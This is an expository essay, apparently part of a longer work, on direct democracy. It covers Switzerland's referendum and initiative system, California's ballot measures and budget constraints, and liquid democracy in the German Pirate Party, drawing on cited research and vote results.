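Parliament can't change the constitution by itself. Every amendment goes to a mandatory referendum and needs a double majority of voters nationwide and of cantons. According to Parlamentsdienste's *Faktenblatt Referendum* (2024), a fact sheet from parliament's own staff, each canton's vote goes the way most of its voters went. Six of the 26 cantons have only half a vote, so there are 23 votes in total and an amendment needs 12. Appenzell Innerrhoden has half a vote for 16,000 inhabitants and Zurich has one for about 1.6 million, which gives each inhabitant of Appenzell Innerrhoden about fifty times as much weight. In 2020, 50.7% of voters backed an initiative to make Swiss companies liable for harm they cause abroad, but it failed because most cantons rejected it.

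An ordinary law takes effect without a popular vote unless 50,000 voters sign a petition against it within 100 days of its publication, or eight cantons together demand a vote. This vote is called an optional referendum, and a simple majority of voters decides it.

Citizens can propose a change to the constitution by collecting 100,000 signatures within 18 months. They can't propose ordinary federal laws this way, so campaigners write quite detailed rules into the constitution. According to Parlamentsdienste's *Faktenblatt Volksinitiative* (2025), Parliament then checks that the initiative deals with a single subject and doesn't violate the most basic international law, such as the bans on torture and slavery. It has thrown out four initiatives and part of a fifth. It can't alter the text, but it recommends a yes or a no. Parliament has 30 months to do this and the vote follows within another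 ten, so an initiative can take almost five years from the first signature to the ballot, compared with the one night the Athenians had to reconsider their decision to condemn Mytilene.

Parliament can also put its own version, called a direct counter-proposal, on the same ballot. Until 1987 voters could say yes to only one of the two. Suppose that under this rule 35% of voters favoured the initiative, 25% favoured the counter-proposal and 40% wanted no change. Both proposals would fail, although 60% of voters wanted reform. Voters can now approve both and say which should take effect if both pass.

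Voters' answers compare every pair of options, so they can reveal a majority cycle. Voters might accept the initiative and reject the counter-proposal, yet prefer the counter-proposal to the initiative. A similar ballot in the canton of Bern appears to have produced a cycle in 2004. The federal rule still gives a clear result in such a case, because the preference between the two proposals matters only if both pass.

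More often, parliament answers an initiative with an indirect counter-proposal, usually an ordinary law that meets some of the sponsors' demands. The sponsors can then withdraw the initiative.

If an initiative passes, its text enters the constitution, but parliament usually has to write a law to put it into practice. Swiss courts must apply federal laws even when they conflict with the constitution, so voters who think parliament has weakened their decision have to collect signatures again.

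### One right at a time

The Swiss built this system over more than 150 years.

| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1848 | Mandatory referendum on constitutional changes, and initiative for an entirely new constitution |
| 1874 | Optional referendum on laws, with 30,000 signatures |
| 1891 | Initiative for a single constitutional amendment, with 50,000 signatures |
| 1921 | Optional referendum on some treaties |
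| 1949 | Later referendum on urgent laws that last more than a year |
| 1977 | Mandatory referendum on joining supranational bodies, and higher signature requirements (50,000 for a referendum, 100,000 for an initiative) |
| 1987 | Right to approve both an initiative and its counter-proposal |
| 2003 | Optional referendum on more treaties |

A country that changes one rule at a time can drop a rule that doesn't work, though Hume thought that politics allows no trials. In 2003 the Swiss voted for a new kind of initiative that could have changed ordinary laws as well as the constitution. Parliament found in 2006 that the procedure was too complicated to use, and voters abolished it in 2009.

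The growth of these rights also had one serious interruption. In the 1930s and during the Second World War, Switzerland's leaders used emergency powers to make many decisions without a referendum, and they were slow to give the powers up. In this case parliament was the threat to direct democracy. Voters narrowly ended the practice in 1949, when 50.7% approved an initiative called "Return to direct democracy".

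### What voters accept, and how many vote

The Federal Statistical Office's *Politics* (2024) records 666 national votes up to March 2024, half of them in the previous 39 years.

| Type of vote | Number since 1848 | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory referendum | 226 | 75% |
| Optional referendum | 209 | 58% |
| Initiative | 231 | 11% |

Swiss voters usually accept measures drafted by parliament and reject those drafted by campaigners, so they don't swing from one policy to another. In September 2026, for example, 70.1% of voters and every canton rejected an initiative on neutrality (Le News, *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security*, 2026).

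Initiatives have increased from less than one a year before 1970 to more than four a year since 2000. Le News' *The rising number of popular initiatives in Switzerland* (2022) mentions population growth as one possible reason. The number of signatures required has fallen from 8% of the electorate in 1891 (50,000) to about 2% today (100,000). SwissCommunity's *The federal popular initiative* suggests that people also had more reason to want to change federal policies because the federal government took over many powers from the cantons.

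Participation in Swiss national votes has lasted for more than a century, with no sign of the collapse we might fear from New England's attendance figures. Turnout averaged 49.7% over the five years to March 2024, up from 45.2% over the five years to 2019 and slightly higher than the 46.7% turnout in the 2023 parliamentary election. In the early 1890s, when only men could vote, turnout in national votes ranged from 46% to 73%, according to Swissvotes, a database at the University of Bern.

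An average turnout of 50% could mean that the same half of eligible voters always votes, or that nearly all of them vote half the time. Power would be much more concentrated in the first case. Voting registers in Geneva and the city of St Gallen suggest that the truth is in between. Many people there vote only on the ballots that interest them, so far more people vote at least once over several years than on any one day, though some never vote.

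Voters also have far fewer questions to decide than they would without a parliament. In the four-year term that ended in 2023, parliament passed 509 acts. Voters decided on 23 of these and on 17 initiatives, about ten questions a year. Another 241 acts, including every annual budget, couldn't go to a referendum. If voters had decided all 509 acts, they would have faced about 127 questions a year.

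### How the threat of a referendum creates coalitions

Suppose a government with 55% of the seats passes a pension law that the opposition hates. The opposition needs signatures from only about 1% of voters to force a referendum. The referendum then delays the law for months, and voters may reject it. The government is often better off giving the opposition part of what it wants while drafting the law. If the opposition keeps winning referendums, the government may do even better by bringing in the opposition's leaders.

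The Radicals, a liberal party, held all seven seats in the Swiss government from 1848. After 1874 their Catholic Conservative opponents used the new optional referendum to defeat one law after another. In December 1891, 69% of voters rejected the purchase of the Swiss Central Railway. The minister responsible, Emil Welti, resigned, and parliament gave his seat to Josef Zemp, the first Catholic Conservative in the government. Zemp had opposed the purchase, but as minister he drew up a plan to nationalise the main railways, and voters approved it in 1898. A farmers' party joined the government in 1929 and the Social Democrats in 1943. Since 1959 the largest parties have nearly always shared the seven seats.

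Proportional representation also helps explain Switzerland's broad coalitions. The country has elected its lower chamber this way since 1919, which makes it hard for one party to govern alone. Belgium and the Netherlands also have broad coalitions, without regular national votes. The initiative can even work against compromise. The Swiss People's Party, a right-wing party with seats in the government, has launched several initiatives that the rest of the government opposed.

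Still, the threat of a referendum probably explains why so few laws go to a vote. Of the 244 acts open to an optional referendum in the term that ended in 2023, opponents forced a vote on 21, and voters rejected eight of them. Members of parliament wrote the other 223 knowing who could collect the 50,000 signatures needed to force a vote, and adjusted them to avoid one. The lack of a vote on those acts therefore doesn't show that the electorate agreed with them.

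Similarly, the success rate of initiatives is low partly because parliament meets some reasonable demands before they reach a vote. In the same term, parliament dealt with 22 initiatives and recommended a yes to none, but it answered 13 with an indirect counter-proposal. The sponsors of five then withdrew them. Voters rejected 13 of the remaining 17 and accepted four.

### Spending: voters as a brake on politicians

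The cantons allow a comparison of stronger and weaker forms of direct democracy within one country. Some require voters to approve any spending project above a certain size, in what is called a mandatory budget referendum. In *Does Direct Democracy Reduce the Size of Government?*, Funk and Gathmann (2009) collected data on 25 cantons from 1890 to 2000 to test whether this requirement reduces total spending.

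After adjusting for measurable differences such as population and age, Funk and Gathmann found that cantons with the rule spent about 9% less. But the reason may have been thriftier voters rather than the rule. In 108 national votes on taxes and spending, voters in those cantons were less willing to approve increases. So Funk and Gathmann compared each canton with itself over time, using the twelve that adopted the rule and the nine that abolished it, and the difference fell to 3.4%.

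That figure may be too small, because cantons tended to adopt the rule after spending had risen, so their spending could still be high even if the rule reduced it. Funk and Gathmann therefore used two factors that they expected to affect whether a canton had the rule but not to affect its spending in any other way: the number of signatures needed to propose a change to the canton's constitution, and whether the canton had the rule twenty years earlier. This method gave an estimated reduction of 9%, or 12% in the version published in 2011.

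The weak point is the assumption that these two factors affect spending in no other way. If a budget referendum stopped a canton from building a hospital twenty years ago, the canton is still saving on nurses today, whether or not it still has the referendum. Funk and Gathmann also found no effect before 1945.

Voters approved 86% of the 461 spending projects put to them between 1980 and 1999, so much of the saving probably comes from politicians not proposing projects they expect voters to reject. The rule may also help balance budgets. Cantons with it spent less but raised about as much revenue, which suggests that the others borrowed to fund some of their extra spending. In every canton, though, an elected parliament drew up the budget and voters could only block parts of it.

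### Citizenship: voters compared with politicians

Until the early 2000s, citizens in most Swiss municipalities voted on each immigrant's application for citizenship. Hainmueller and Hangartner (2013), in *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?*, found that in municipalities with secret ballots, the applicant's country of origin affected the result more than any other characteristic, including how well they spoke the language.

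In 2003 the Federal Court ruled that secret ballots on citizenship applications were unconstitutional. Rejected applicants had a right to appeal and so were entitled to reasons, which a secret ballot doesn't provide. Further rulings and new cantonal laws pushed municipalities with open assemblies to change too. About 600 municipalities studied in Hainmueller and Hangartner's *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019) handed the decision to elected councils. This made a good natural experiment because the municipalities hadn't chosen to switch.

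Under direct democracy, about 2% of eligible foreigners became citizens each year. The switch raised this by 1.22 percentage points, or about 60%, and the effect grew over the next three years. A better group of applicants can't explain the sudden rise, because applications took three to five years to process and those who benefited had applied before the change. The rate also hadn't been rising unusually in the five years before. Hainmueller and Hangartner found no change in the rate for people married to Swiss citizens, whose applications go to a federal office.

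Councillors had to give reasons for a rejection, and a court could check those reasons. They may not have been more tolerant than the people who elected them. If the need to give reasons explains the increase, the switch should have made the most difference where voters were most hostile to immigrants. It did, and it made almost no difference where the Swiss People's Party was weak. Immigrants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia gained most. The increase was about as large in municipalities that had voted by secret ballot as in those that had voted at assemblies, so neither secrecy nor discussion had protected applicants much.

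These were decisions about individuals, and the results may not apply to general laws. But they point to a problem for full direct democracy, which is that millions of voters can't give a joint reason for their decision. Better information or higher turnout wouldn't solve this. A court could still overrule the voters, as the Federal Court did here, but it would have to judge the result without knowing why they voted for it.

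### Votes that tested the system

The following table gives the results of the best-known cases. Only men could vote in the first two.

| Year | Proposal | Yes | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | National vote for women | 33% | 67% |
| 1971 | National vote for women | 66% | 58% |
| 2009 | Ban on building minarets | 58% | 54% |
| 2014 | Quotas on immigration | 50.3% | 57% |
| 2020 | End of free movement with the European Union | 38% | 59% |
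| 2021 | Electronic identity issued by private firms | 36% | 51% |
| 2025 | Electronic identity issued by the state | 50.4% | 50% |
| 2026 | Population cap of ten million | 45% | 59% |

The reversal on women's suffrage took twelve years and followed a large change in opinion, so it isn't evidence of unstable voting. The problem was that the first decision was so stable. Parliament had approved votes for women by 1959, but the men who already had the vote could refuse to extend it to women.

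The minaret ban, which the government and parliament both opposed, is also stable and remains in the constitution. Initiatives rarely succeed, but several that did were aimed at religious minorities. The first initiative the Swiss accepted, in 1893, banned slaughtering animals without stunning them, which made Jewish ritual slaughter illegal. Supporters presented it as an animal welfare measure, though many historians see antisemitism as one of the motives. In 2021, voters accepted a ban on covering the face in public (Année Politique Suisse, *Die politische Zahl*, 2022).

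Immigration is a better test of whether policies fit together. The 2014 initiative passed by fewer than 20,000 votes out of 2.9 million. It required annual quotas within three years, but a treaty with the European Union guaranteed the free movement of workers, and breaking that treaty would have put others at risk. In 2016 parliament passed a law without quotas, which mainly required employers in occupations with high unemployment to report their vacancies to job centres first. The Swiss People's Party called this a betrayal but didn't collect signatures against the law.

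Parliament had set aside the plain meaning of a popular vote. Yet when the party asked voters in 2020 to end free movement outright, 62% voted no. Many people seem to have wanted both fewer immigrants and good relations with Europe, and they had no way to say on the 2014 ballot which they wanted more. A country without a parliament would need another way to deal with conflicting popular decisions.

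The question returned in June 2026, when the People's Party proposed keeping the population below ten million until 2050. The population was about 9.1 million at the end of 2025 (Digital Watch, *Population cap proposal rejected by Swiss voters*). The initiative could ultimately have forced Switzerland to end free movement (Lavanchy, *Analysis of the Swiss vote against capping the population at 10 million*, 2026). It lost by 54.8% to 45.2% and also failed to win most cantons. The party's president promised to keep pushing (Brussels Signal, *Swiss voters reject bid to cap population and tighten immigration*, 2026). Riker expected losers to try again, and Swiss rules let them, but each attempt takes years and another 100,000 signatures.

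The two electronic identity votes were on different proposals, so the second result was not a reversal of the first. Many voters in 2021 objected to private companies issuing an official identity. Parliament then wrote a new law that gave the job to the state, and it narrowly passed. Rejecting a law can be useful if lawmakers find out what was wrong with it and try again.

Swiss voters gave similar answers when they were asked much the same question more than once. Opponents forced three votes on the Covid-19 law and its amendments, two in 2021 and one in 2023. The yes vote was 60%, 62% and 62%.

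Swiss pension votes show how easily separate decisions can conflict. In March 2024 voters added a thirteenth monthly pension payment each year and, on the same day, refused to raise the retirement age. In November 2026 they also rejected a pension tax rise, according to Le News' *Swiss voters reject pension tax rise and back easing of arms export* (2026). Together these votes increased pension spending without providing the extra money to pay for it. In 2022 parliament had avoided this problem by linking a higher retirement age for women to a higher sales tax, so that neither would take effect unless both passed. Both did, although the higher retirement age won only 50.6% of the vote.

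### The forged signatures

In September 2024 the newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger* reported that companies paid to collect signatures were suspected of forging many of them. The Federal Chancellery, which oversees national votes, had already filed a criminal complaint in 2022, and the suspicions involved about a dozen initiatives. The Chancellery said it had no reliable evidence that any initiative had reached a vote without enough genuine signatures. Municipalities check signatures against the electoral register, but a forgery that uses a real voter's name and details may pass this check.

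The affair matters because signatures decide what the country votes on. At five francs each, 100,000 signatures cost half a million francs, so a rich group can pay to get a proposal onto the ballot even when every signature is real. In Switzerland, this leads to a vote on one amendment, after parliament has given its view. If signatures were the only way to make a law, people could make far more money by collecting or forging them.

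### If there were no parliament

The Swiss record gives good reason to expect that a mass electorate could vote several times a year for generations without losing interest or constantly reversing itself. It also suggests that voters would resist some attempts to replace the constitution. In 1935, groups sympathetic to fascism helped force a vote on writing a new one, and more than 70% of voters rejected the proposal. The double-majority rule and the courts could exist without a parliament and would still slow down a narrow majority.

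The Swiss record doesn't show whether half the electorate would still turn out for 127 questions a year, or whether those who voted would understand them. Voters' caution might also become a weakness. If every law had to start as an initiative, and voters saw four a year and accepted 11% of them, the country would pass about one law every two years. The real figure would surely be higher, since campaigners would have to propose the moderate laws that parliament now passes, but nobody knows how often voters would accept them.

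Bargaining would be the hardest thing to replace. The sponsors of a law would still need a majority, so they might consult their opponents before writing it. But Swiss parties, like the men who ran the Indonesian villages, can trade a concession this year for one next year. A committee formed to pass a single law would have little to offer in such a deal because it disbands afterward.

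## California and other American states: large electorates writing law

Swiss campaigners can propose only constitutional amendments, and parliament usually writes the laws that put them into practice. Californians can propose ordinary laws too, and if voters approve one, it takes effect in the campaigners' own words. According to the California Secretary of State's *Official Declaration of the Vote Results on State Ballot Measures*, over 15 million people voted on same-sex marriage in 2024, which is nearly three times the entire Swiss electorate. Voters can overrule California's elected legislature much more easily than it can overrule them.

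### How an initiative becomes law

South Dakota adopted the initiative in 1898, and 24 of the 50 states now have it. The law professor Elizabeth Garrett reports that voters in these states approved 840 statewide initiatives between 1904 and 2000.

In California, a sponsor first writes the text of a proposal. The state's attorney general gives it an official title and summary, and the sponsor then has a few months to collect signatures. An ordinary law needs signatures equal to 5% of the vote in the last election for governor, and a constitutional amendment needs 8%. For the November 2026 ballot, that meant 546,651 signatures for a law and 874,641 for an amendment, according to the California Secretary of State (2026). Officials check a random sample, and if it suggests that the number of valid signatures is more than 110% of the requirement, they don't check the rest. The proposal becomes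 law if a simple majority of those voting approve it.

California's legislature can't edit an initiative before the vote, or amend it afterwards unless the initiative allows this or voters agree. A drafting mistake can therefore stay in force until somebody persuades voters to correct it. Matsusaka notes in *Direct Democracy and Fiscal Gridlock* that every other initiative state lets lawmakers amend a successful initiative after a certain time. Californians passed 34% of the 288 initiatives they voted on up to 2003, compared with 11% in Switzerland.

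### Proposition 13 and the measures that followed

In 1978, just under two-thirds of California voters approved Proposition 13, which limited the property tax to 1% of a property's assessed value. It also capped increases in that value at 2% a year until the property was sold. Suppose a family bought a house for $100,000 in 1978. After 25 years, its assessed value could be no more than $164,000, and the tax about $1,640 a year. A neighbour who then paid $500,000 for an identical house would owe $5,000.

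Proposition 13 cut local property tax revenue by about half. The state made up most of the loss for several years, so a vote to cut local taxes raised state spending. Voters did not have to choose which services to cut or which other tax to raise. They made some of those choices in separate ballot measures over the next five decades.

| Year | What voters decided |
|---|---|
| 1978 | Proposition 13 limits the property tax and requires two-thirds majorities for many other tax increases |
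| 1988 | Proposition 98 guarantees schools and community colleges a minimum level of funding |
| 1996 | Proposition 218 confirms that local taxes for a specific purpose need two-thirds of the vote |
| 2010 | Proposition 25 lets the legislature pass a budget by simple majority instead of two-thirds |
| 2012 | Proposition 30 temporarily raises income tax on high earners |
| 2026 | Proposition 3 makes the tax on high earners permanent |

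In early 2003, California faced a deficit of about $30 billion. Voters removed the governor, Gray Davis, that autumn, but many commentators blamed the voters for the deficit. The economist Laura D'Andrea Tyson wrote that initiatives had committed about 70% of state spending in advance.

Matsusaka, an economist who also heads an institute that studies initiatives, reviewed all 98 that Californians had approved since 1912. He found 15 that still locked in spending in 2003–04. Together they committed $32.1 billion of a $101 billion budget, though the share depends on what is counted. Proposition 98 alone accounted for $30 billion.

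| What counts as locked in | Share |
|---|---|
| All money that initiatives committed, out of all state spending | 32% |
| The same, out of the state's main account, the General Fund | 44% |
| Only money that lawmakers might otherwise have cut, out of all state spending | 16% |
| Everything except Proposition 98, out of all state spending | 2% |

The 16% figure depends on how far lawmakers could have cut school spending without Proposition 98. Matsusaka assumed that they would never have spent less per pupil than Utah, the state that spent least. At Utah's level, California would still have paid about $16 billion of the $30 billion. Proposition 98 therefore protected at most about $14 billion from cuts, and the other 14 initiatives add about $2 billion.

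He also tried to estimate the indirect cost of Proposition 13. By 2003–04 it was costing local governments about $30 billion a year, half of it school money that he had already counted under Proposition 98. He estimated that local governments had replaced $12.5 billion of the other half through fees and charges, and $2.5 billion through a sales tax increase that voters approved in the early 1990s. That left nothing for the state to cover. But the $12.5 billion rests on a rough guess that half of all local fees existed because of Proposition 13. If the true share was a quarter, the state had to cover about $6 billion more.

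Researchers writing for LSE (2019), the London School of Economics' blog site, side with the critics. They argue that budgeting by ballot restricts lawmakers most in bad years and commits later generations to the priorities of earlier ones. Matsusaka's own figures give this some support. A $30 billion deficit equaled three-quarters of the $40 billion that initiatives had left free in the General Fund, so lawmakers could hardly have closed it by cuts alone.

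Matsusaka replies that legislators could have raised taxes, since initiatives put almost no limits on income, sales or corporate tax rates. However, his count leaves out Proposition 13's requirement that two-thirds of each house approve any state tax increase, which let 14 of the 40 senators block one. In March 2004, voters agreed to borrow up to $15 billion to cover past deficits.

Initiatives therefore made the budget harder, but not impossible, to balance. California may also be an unusually bad case. Matsusaka (2025) reviews the research and reports that taxes and spending differ only modestly between places with and without direct democracy, and that researchers can't detect a difference in debt. That counts against the fear that voters will always cut taxes while demanding more services. But every American state has a legislature that can adjust the parts of the budget that initiatives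 don't control. Those parts made up most of California's budget in 2003, and without a legislature, voters would have had to make the adjustments themselves.

Californians do sometimes make such repairs. In November 2026 they voted to let the state save more in good years by raising the limit on its reserves from 10% of tax revenue to 20% (LAist, *Californians vote to grow the state's savings amid AI-driven economic boom*, 2026). On the same day, they rejected a tax on billionaires (Walters, *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, 2026) and made the tax on high earners permanent.

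### Why voters might not bother to learn

California's November 2026 ballot had 14 statewide measures. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs explained why a sensible person might not study them. Learning about a measure pays off only if

chance of casting the deciding vote × benefit if the better side wins > cost of learning

Suppose the right result is worth $1,000 to you and an hour of reading takes time you value at $20. You expect the yes vote to fall between 40% and 60%, with every result in that range equally likely. The chance that your vote breaks a tie is then roughly five divided by the number of voters.

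| Number of voters | Chance of casting the deciding vote | What that chance is worth to you |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 20 | $50 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 50 cents |
| 15 million | 1 in 3 million | 0.03 cents |

An hour spent learning about the question on the ballot is worthwhile for a voter in a small town meeting, but a voter in California would need to gain $60 million from the right result to justify it. Economists call the decision not to learn rational ignorance, because each voter is behaving sensibly even though the electorate as a whole ends up badly informed. This problem clearly gets worse as the number of voters grows, unlike most problems with direct democracy.

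The model is incomplete, since it also implies that hardly anyone should vote. People who care about others have more reason to learn about a law than the model implies. If a law is worth $100 to each of California's 39 million residents, a 1 in 3 million chance of deciding it is worth $1,300 to them collectively. A public-spirited voter might well read for an hour to get that vote right, though perhaps not 14 times, and even fewer people would do it for 200 laws a year.

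### Voting by endorsement

Voters may not need to read a proposed law if they know who supports it. In 1988, Californians voted on five complicated car insurance initiatives, some of which contradicted each other. Insurance companies spent more than $65 million on the campaign, trial lawyers about $15 million and consumer groups about $2 million. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) asked voters what the initiatives would do and what position the insurance industry took on each.

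He then compared how people voted. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each of two groups of poorly informed voters and the well-informed voters who also knew the industry's position.

| Initiative | Poorly informed, but knew the industry's position | Poorly informed, and did not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 100 | 0.5 | 27.8 |
| Proposition 101 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| Proposition 103 | 0.6 | 49.4 |
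| Proposition 104 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| Proposition 106 | 2.0 | 34.8 |

Knowing one fact made people who knew little else vote almost exactly like people who knew much more. Despite the insurers' spending, the only initiative to pass was Proposition 103, which consumer campaigners had written and the industry opposed.

Lupia's scoring method partly explains the near-perfect match. He gave people credit for not ticking a wrong answer, so someone who left most of the survey blank could count as well informed. If blanks earn nothing and wrong answers lose a point, the differences in the middle column rise to between 3 and 8 points. Those in the last column are still between 11 and 36, so the main finding holds.

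The result also has limits that rescoring can't fix. Lupia's questions tested whether people knew what each initiative contained, not whether they understood how it would affect insurance prices, so even his well-informed voters may have been wrong about the consequences. People who knew the industry's position may also have differed in other ways from those who didn't, for example by following the news more closely.

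An endorsement is useful only if voters can see who made it. In 1988 the insurers passed some of their money through groups that sounded as if they represented consumers. Lupia (1991) used a model and laboratory experiments in *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* and found that sensible voters without trustworthy signals can choose the option they would like least if they understood it. This gives wealthy groups a chance to manipulate the result.

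Endorsements could also make voters' mistakes less independent. If four million people follow the same environmental group and it misreads a law, they all make the same mistake, much like the voters who got the same news in the earlier example about Condorcet's jury theorem. The group can tell its followers whether a law protects forests, but it has little reason to tell them whether the state can afford that law and the 13 others on the ballot.

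### Money and signatures

Campaigns for and against California's ballot measures spent $4.2 billion between 2000 and 2020, almost three times what campaigns for the state legislature spent, according to Matsusaka. Corporations supplied $2 billion of it, unions about $650 million, and rich individuals about the same amount. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent $205 million on an initiative that let them keep treating drivers as independent contractors. Unions spent $19 million against it, and it passed. In 2026, the campaigns over all 14 measures spent nearly $1 billion, a record, according to Echelman's *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions* (2026).

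Matsusaka nevertheless argues that businesses and unions do worse under direct democracy than in a legislature. A company can lobby 120 lawmakers or give one of their cousins a job, but it can't do that with 15 million voters. He examined business-related state initiatives over more than a century and found many more against business interests than in favour of them.

That finding is better evidence of who proposes initiatives than of who benefits from them. If a company spends $100 million to defeat a popular proposal, there is no new law to show that it succeeded. The political scientist Elisabeth Gerber found in *The Populist Paradox* (1999) that business groups were much better at blocking initiatives than at passing them. The ability to block would matter even more in a full direct democracy, where every law would have to win a popular vote.

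Money also affects what gets onto the ballot. Most petitioners work for signature-collecting firms. At $10 a signature, qualifying a constitutional amendment for the ballot would cost nearly $9 million before the campaign began. American courts have struck down bans on paying petitioners and don't allow limits on campaign spending.

A sponsor with enough signatures can bargain with the government before anyone votes. In 2026, the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association, named after a leader of the Proposition 13 campaign, had enough signatures for an initiative on local taxes. A 2017 ruling by the state's highest court had let taxes proposed by citizens pass with a simple majority instead of two-thirds. The initiative would have restored the two-thirds requirement and cancelled some taxes that voters had already approved. According to Ballotpedia, most of its funding came from a committee of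 the California Business Roundtable, a group of large employers.

In response, the legislature had prepared a measure requiring any initiative that would raise a voting threshold to reach that threshold itself. Burke, Williams & Sorensen's *Public Law Update* (2026) describes how the two sides made a deal just before the June deadline. Both withdrew their measures, and the legislature put a milder one, Proposition 43, on the ballot. It would have required a two-thirds vote for future local taxes proposed by citizens but left existing ones alone. The legislature approved it by 35 to 1 in the Senate and 68 to 2 in the Assembly.

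Voters then rejected it. The deal resembles the bargaining that the threat of a referendum produces in Switzerland, and like the Swiss version, it needed elected politicians who could negotiate for the other side. But none of the negotiators could promise how the public would vote.

Official wording may have played a part, although nobody has measured how much. The Jarvis association called its original initiative the Local Taxpayer Protection Act to Save Proposition 13. Proposition 43 appeared on the ballot as "Limits Voters' Ability to Raise Revenues for Local Government Services". Choosing a title is a form of agenda control, and someone would still have to choose titles in a full direct democracy.

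### What majorities do to minorities

In *Putting Civil Rights to a Popular Vote* (1997), the political scientist Barbara Gamble examined state and local votes on issues such as housing discrimination, school desegregation and gay rights. Voters approved more than three-quarters of the measures that restricted minorities' rights, but only about a third of initiatives and petition referendums on all subjects.

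Todd Donovan and Shaun Bowler replied in *Direct Democracy and Minority Rights* (1998) that the size of the electorate matters. They found that measures restricting gay rights did better in small communities than in whole states. This fits Madison's argument about large countries in *The Federalist 10*. The finding suggests that a nation might treat minorities better than a town does, although the Swiss ban on minarets shows that a national electorate can single out a minority too.

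In a 2002 study of California votes, Zoltan Hajnal, Elisabeth Gerber and Hugh Louch found that Black, Latino and Asian American voters were about as likely as white voters to be on the winning side. But on the few measures aimed at racial or ethnic minorities, Latino voters in particular tended to lose. A group could win 60 out of 100 votes on bonds, parks and insurance and still lose all five votes on whether its children could go to school.

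Voters can change their minds about a minority, but it may take a long time. Californians voted against same-sex marriage in 2000 and 2008, then put a right to marry into the state constitution in 2024 with 62.6% of the vote. Federal courts had made same-sex marriage legal there in 2013, but couples who wanted to marry in 2009 would have waited 15 years if they had depended on the voters.

Elected politicians have passed discriminatory laws too. In 1996, Congress refused federal recognition to same-sex marriages. To show that direct democracy is worse, we need to compare how voters and politicians decide the same question, as the study of Swiss citizenship applications did. American evidence of that kind is scarce, and Matsusaka, who generally defends direct democracy, calls it limited and mixed. Courts have protected minorities against both voters and legislatures, so a full direct democracy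 would reduce that protection more by weakening its courts than by abolishing its parliament.

### Do voters protect their own power?

In November 2026, voters in seven states decided measures about direct democracy itself. *Voters Are Siding with Direct Democracy in Seven States* (Sabino, 2026) and later reports on California give the results.

| State | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri | Make the initiative a fundamental right | Passed by 20 points |
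| Montana | Make the initiative a fundamental right | Passed by 30 points |
| North Dakota, South Dakota, Utah | Require 60% to pass some constitutional amendments | Rejected in all three |
| Idaho | Ban future initiatives on drug policy | Rejected |
| California | Require two-thirds for local taxes that citizens propose for a specific purpose | Rejected |

California counts slowly, and the result on Proposition 43 was still open two days after the election. The Associated Press has since projected that the measure failed, according to CBS News' *Proposition 43 rejected by California voters, AP projects*. The state has until 11 December to certify the figures.

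The Missouri and Montana amendments followed years of conflict over initiatives. Voters had used them to protect abortion rights and legalise marijuana, and Republican officials responded by making them harder to launch. Sabino (2026) reports in *To Protect Direct Democracy, Two States Are Mulling a New Approach* that Montana introduced the highest fee in the country for starting an initiative campaign. Because the initiative is now a fundamental right in both states, courts should strike down such obstacles unless the state has an exceptionally strong reason for them.

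These results are good evidence that voters will defend direct democracy when somebody openly asks them to give it up, but weaker evidence that it can protect itself. Officials didn't need a popular vote to impose the fee in Montana, and voters could respond only by collecting enough signatures to change the constitution. The new protection also depends on judges being willing to enforce it.

Voters have sometimes limited their own power, too, by making it harder for later majorities to act. In 2006, 58% of Florida voters approved a rule that future constitutional amendments need 60%. In California, Proposition 13 imposed two-thirds requirements after winning slightly less than two-thirds of the vote.

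A full direct democracy would have no legislature trying to take the initiative away, but it would still need officials to check signatures, write titles and set fees. If they tripled the fee or wrote a misleading title for a proposal to remove them, voters would need a way to overrule them that didn't depend on the same officials.

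## Parties and online organisations run by member vote

A Vermont town meeting takes almost four hours, but a member of an online party can vote from home in a few minutes. If time and travel are what keep people out of direct democracy, online organisations should have much higher participation than the towns.

In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels studied Europe's socialist parties, which believed in equality, and found that a few leaders ran each one. He thought this would happen in any large organisation and called it the iron law of oligarchy. One of his reasons was that thousands of members can't meet to settle every question, an obstacle the internet has largely removed. His other reasons still apply. Full-time officials learn things that ordinary members don't know, they control the money and the newspapers, and most members are happy to leave the work to them.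 If Michels was right, the leaders of an online party will choose what its members vote on, and most members will soon lose interest.

### Liquid democracy

Some online organisations have tried to reduce the work of voting through liquid democracy, in which each member may vote directly or pass the vote to a delegate, who may pass it on. Suppose Dora knows little about farming and delegates her vote to Emil, who delegates to Fay, a vet. If only Fay votes on a farming law, her vote counts three times. If Emil votes too, he casts two votes (his and Dora's) and Fay casts one. Unlike someone represented by a member of parliament, Dora can vote for herself whenever she likes, choose a different delegate for taxes, or take her vote back from Emil at any time.

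If Fay forgets to vote, all three votes are lost. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) gives an example in which six of ten voters prefer one option, but it loses because a popular delegate doesn't vote and five ballots disappear. Votes can also disappear if Fay delegates to Dora, because the delegations then form a loop.

### The German Pirate Party

The German Pirate Party, which campaigned for internet freedom and looser copyright law, ran the largest trial of liquid democracy. From 2010 its members used a platform called LiquidFeedback to propose policies, suggest rival versions and vote. Kling, Kunegis and colleagues analysed the platform's records from August 2010 to November 2013 in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015). The platform had 13,836 registered users, who cast 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals.

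That is an average of 77 votes per proposal. Proposals needed a minimum number of supporters to reach a vote, so those that reached one probably received more votes than this average, but only a small fraction of members can have voted on a typical question. About a quarter of users voted more than ten times, and 54 people voted more than 1,000 times.

Delegated votes were concentrated too. Most members received none, while 38 people held more than 100 at some point, and the inequality grew over time. Members had often disagreed with the people they delegated to. Before the delegation, the two had agreed on 61% of the proposals they both voted on, compared with 51% for two members picked at random.

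The leading delegates changed fewer results than you might expect from these figures. When Kling and colleagues removed all delegated votes from the count, 85% of results stayed the same. Powerful delegates overturned only about a third of the results they could have, and they sided with the majority more often than ordinary members did. However, removing the delegated votes treats everyone who delegated as if they would otherwise not have voted. If they would have voted themselves, delegation may have changed more than 15% of results.

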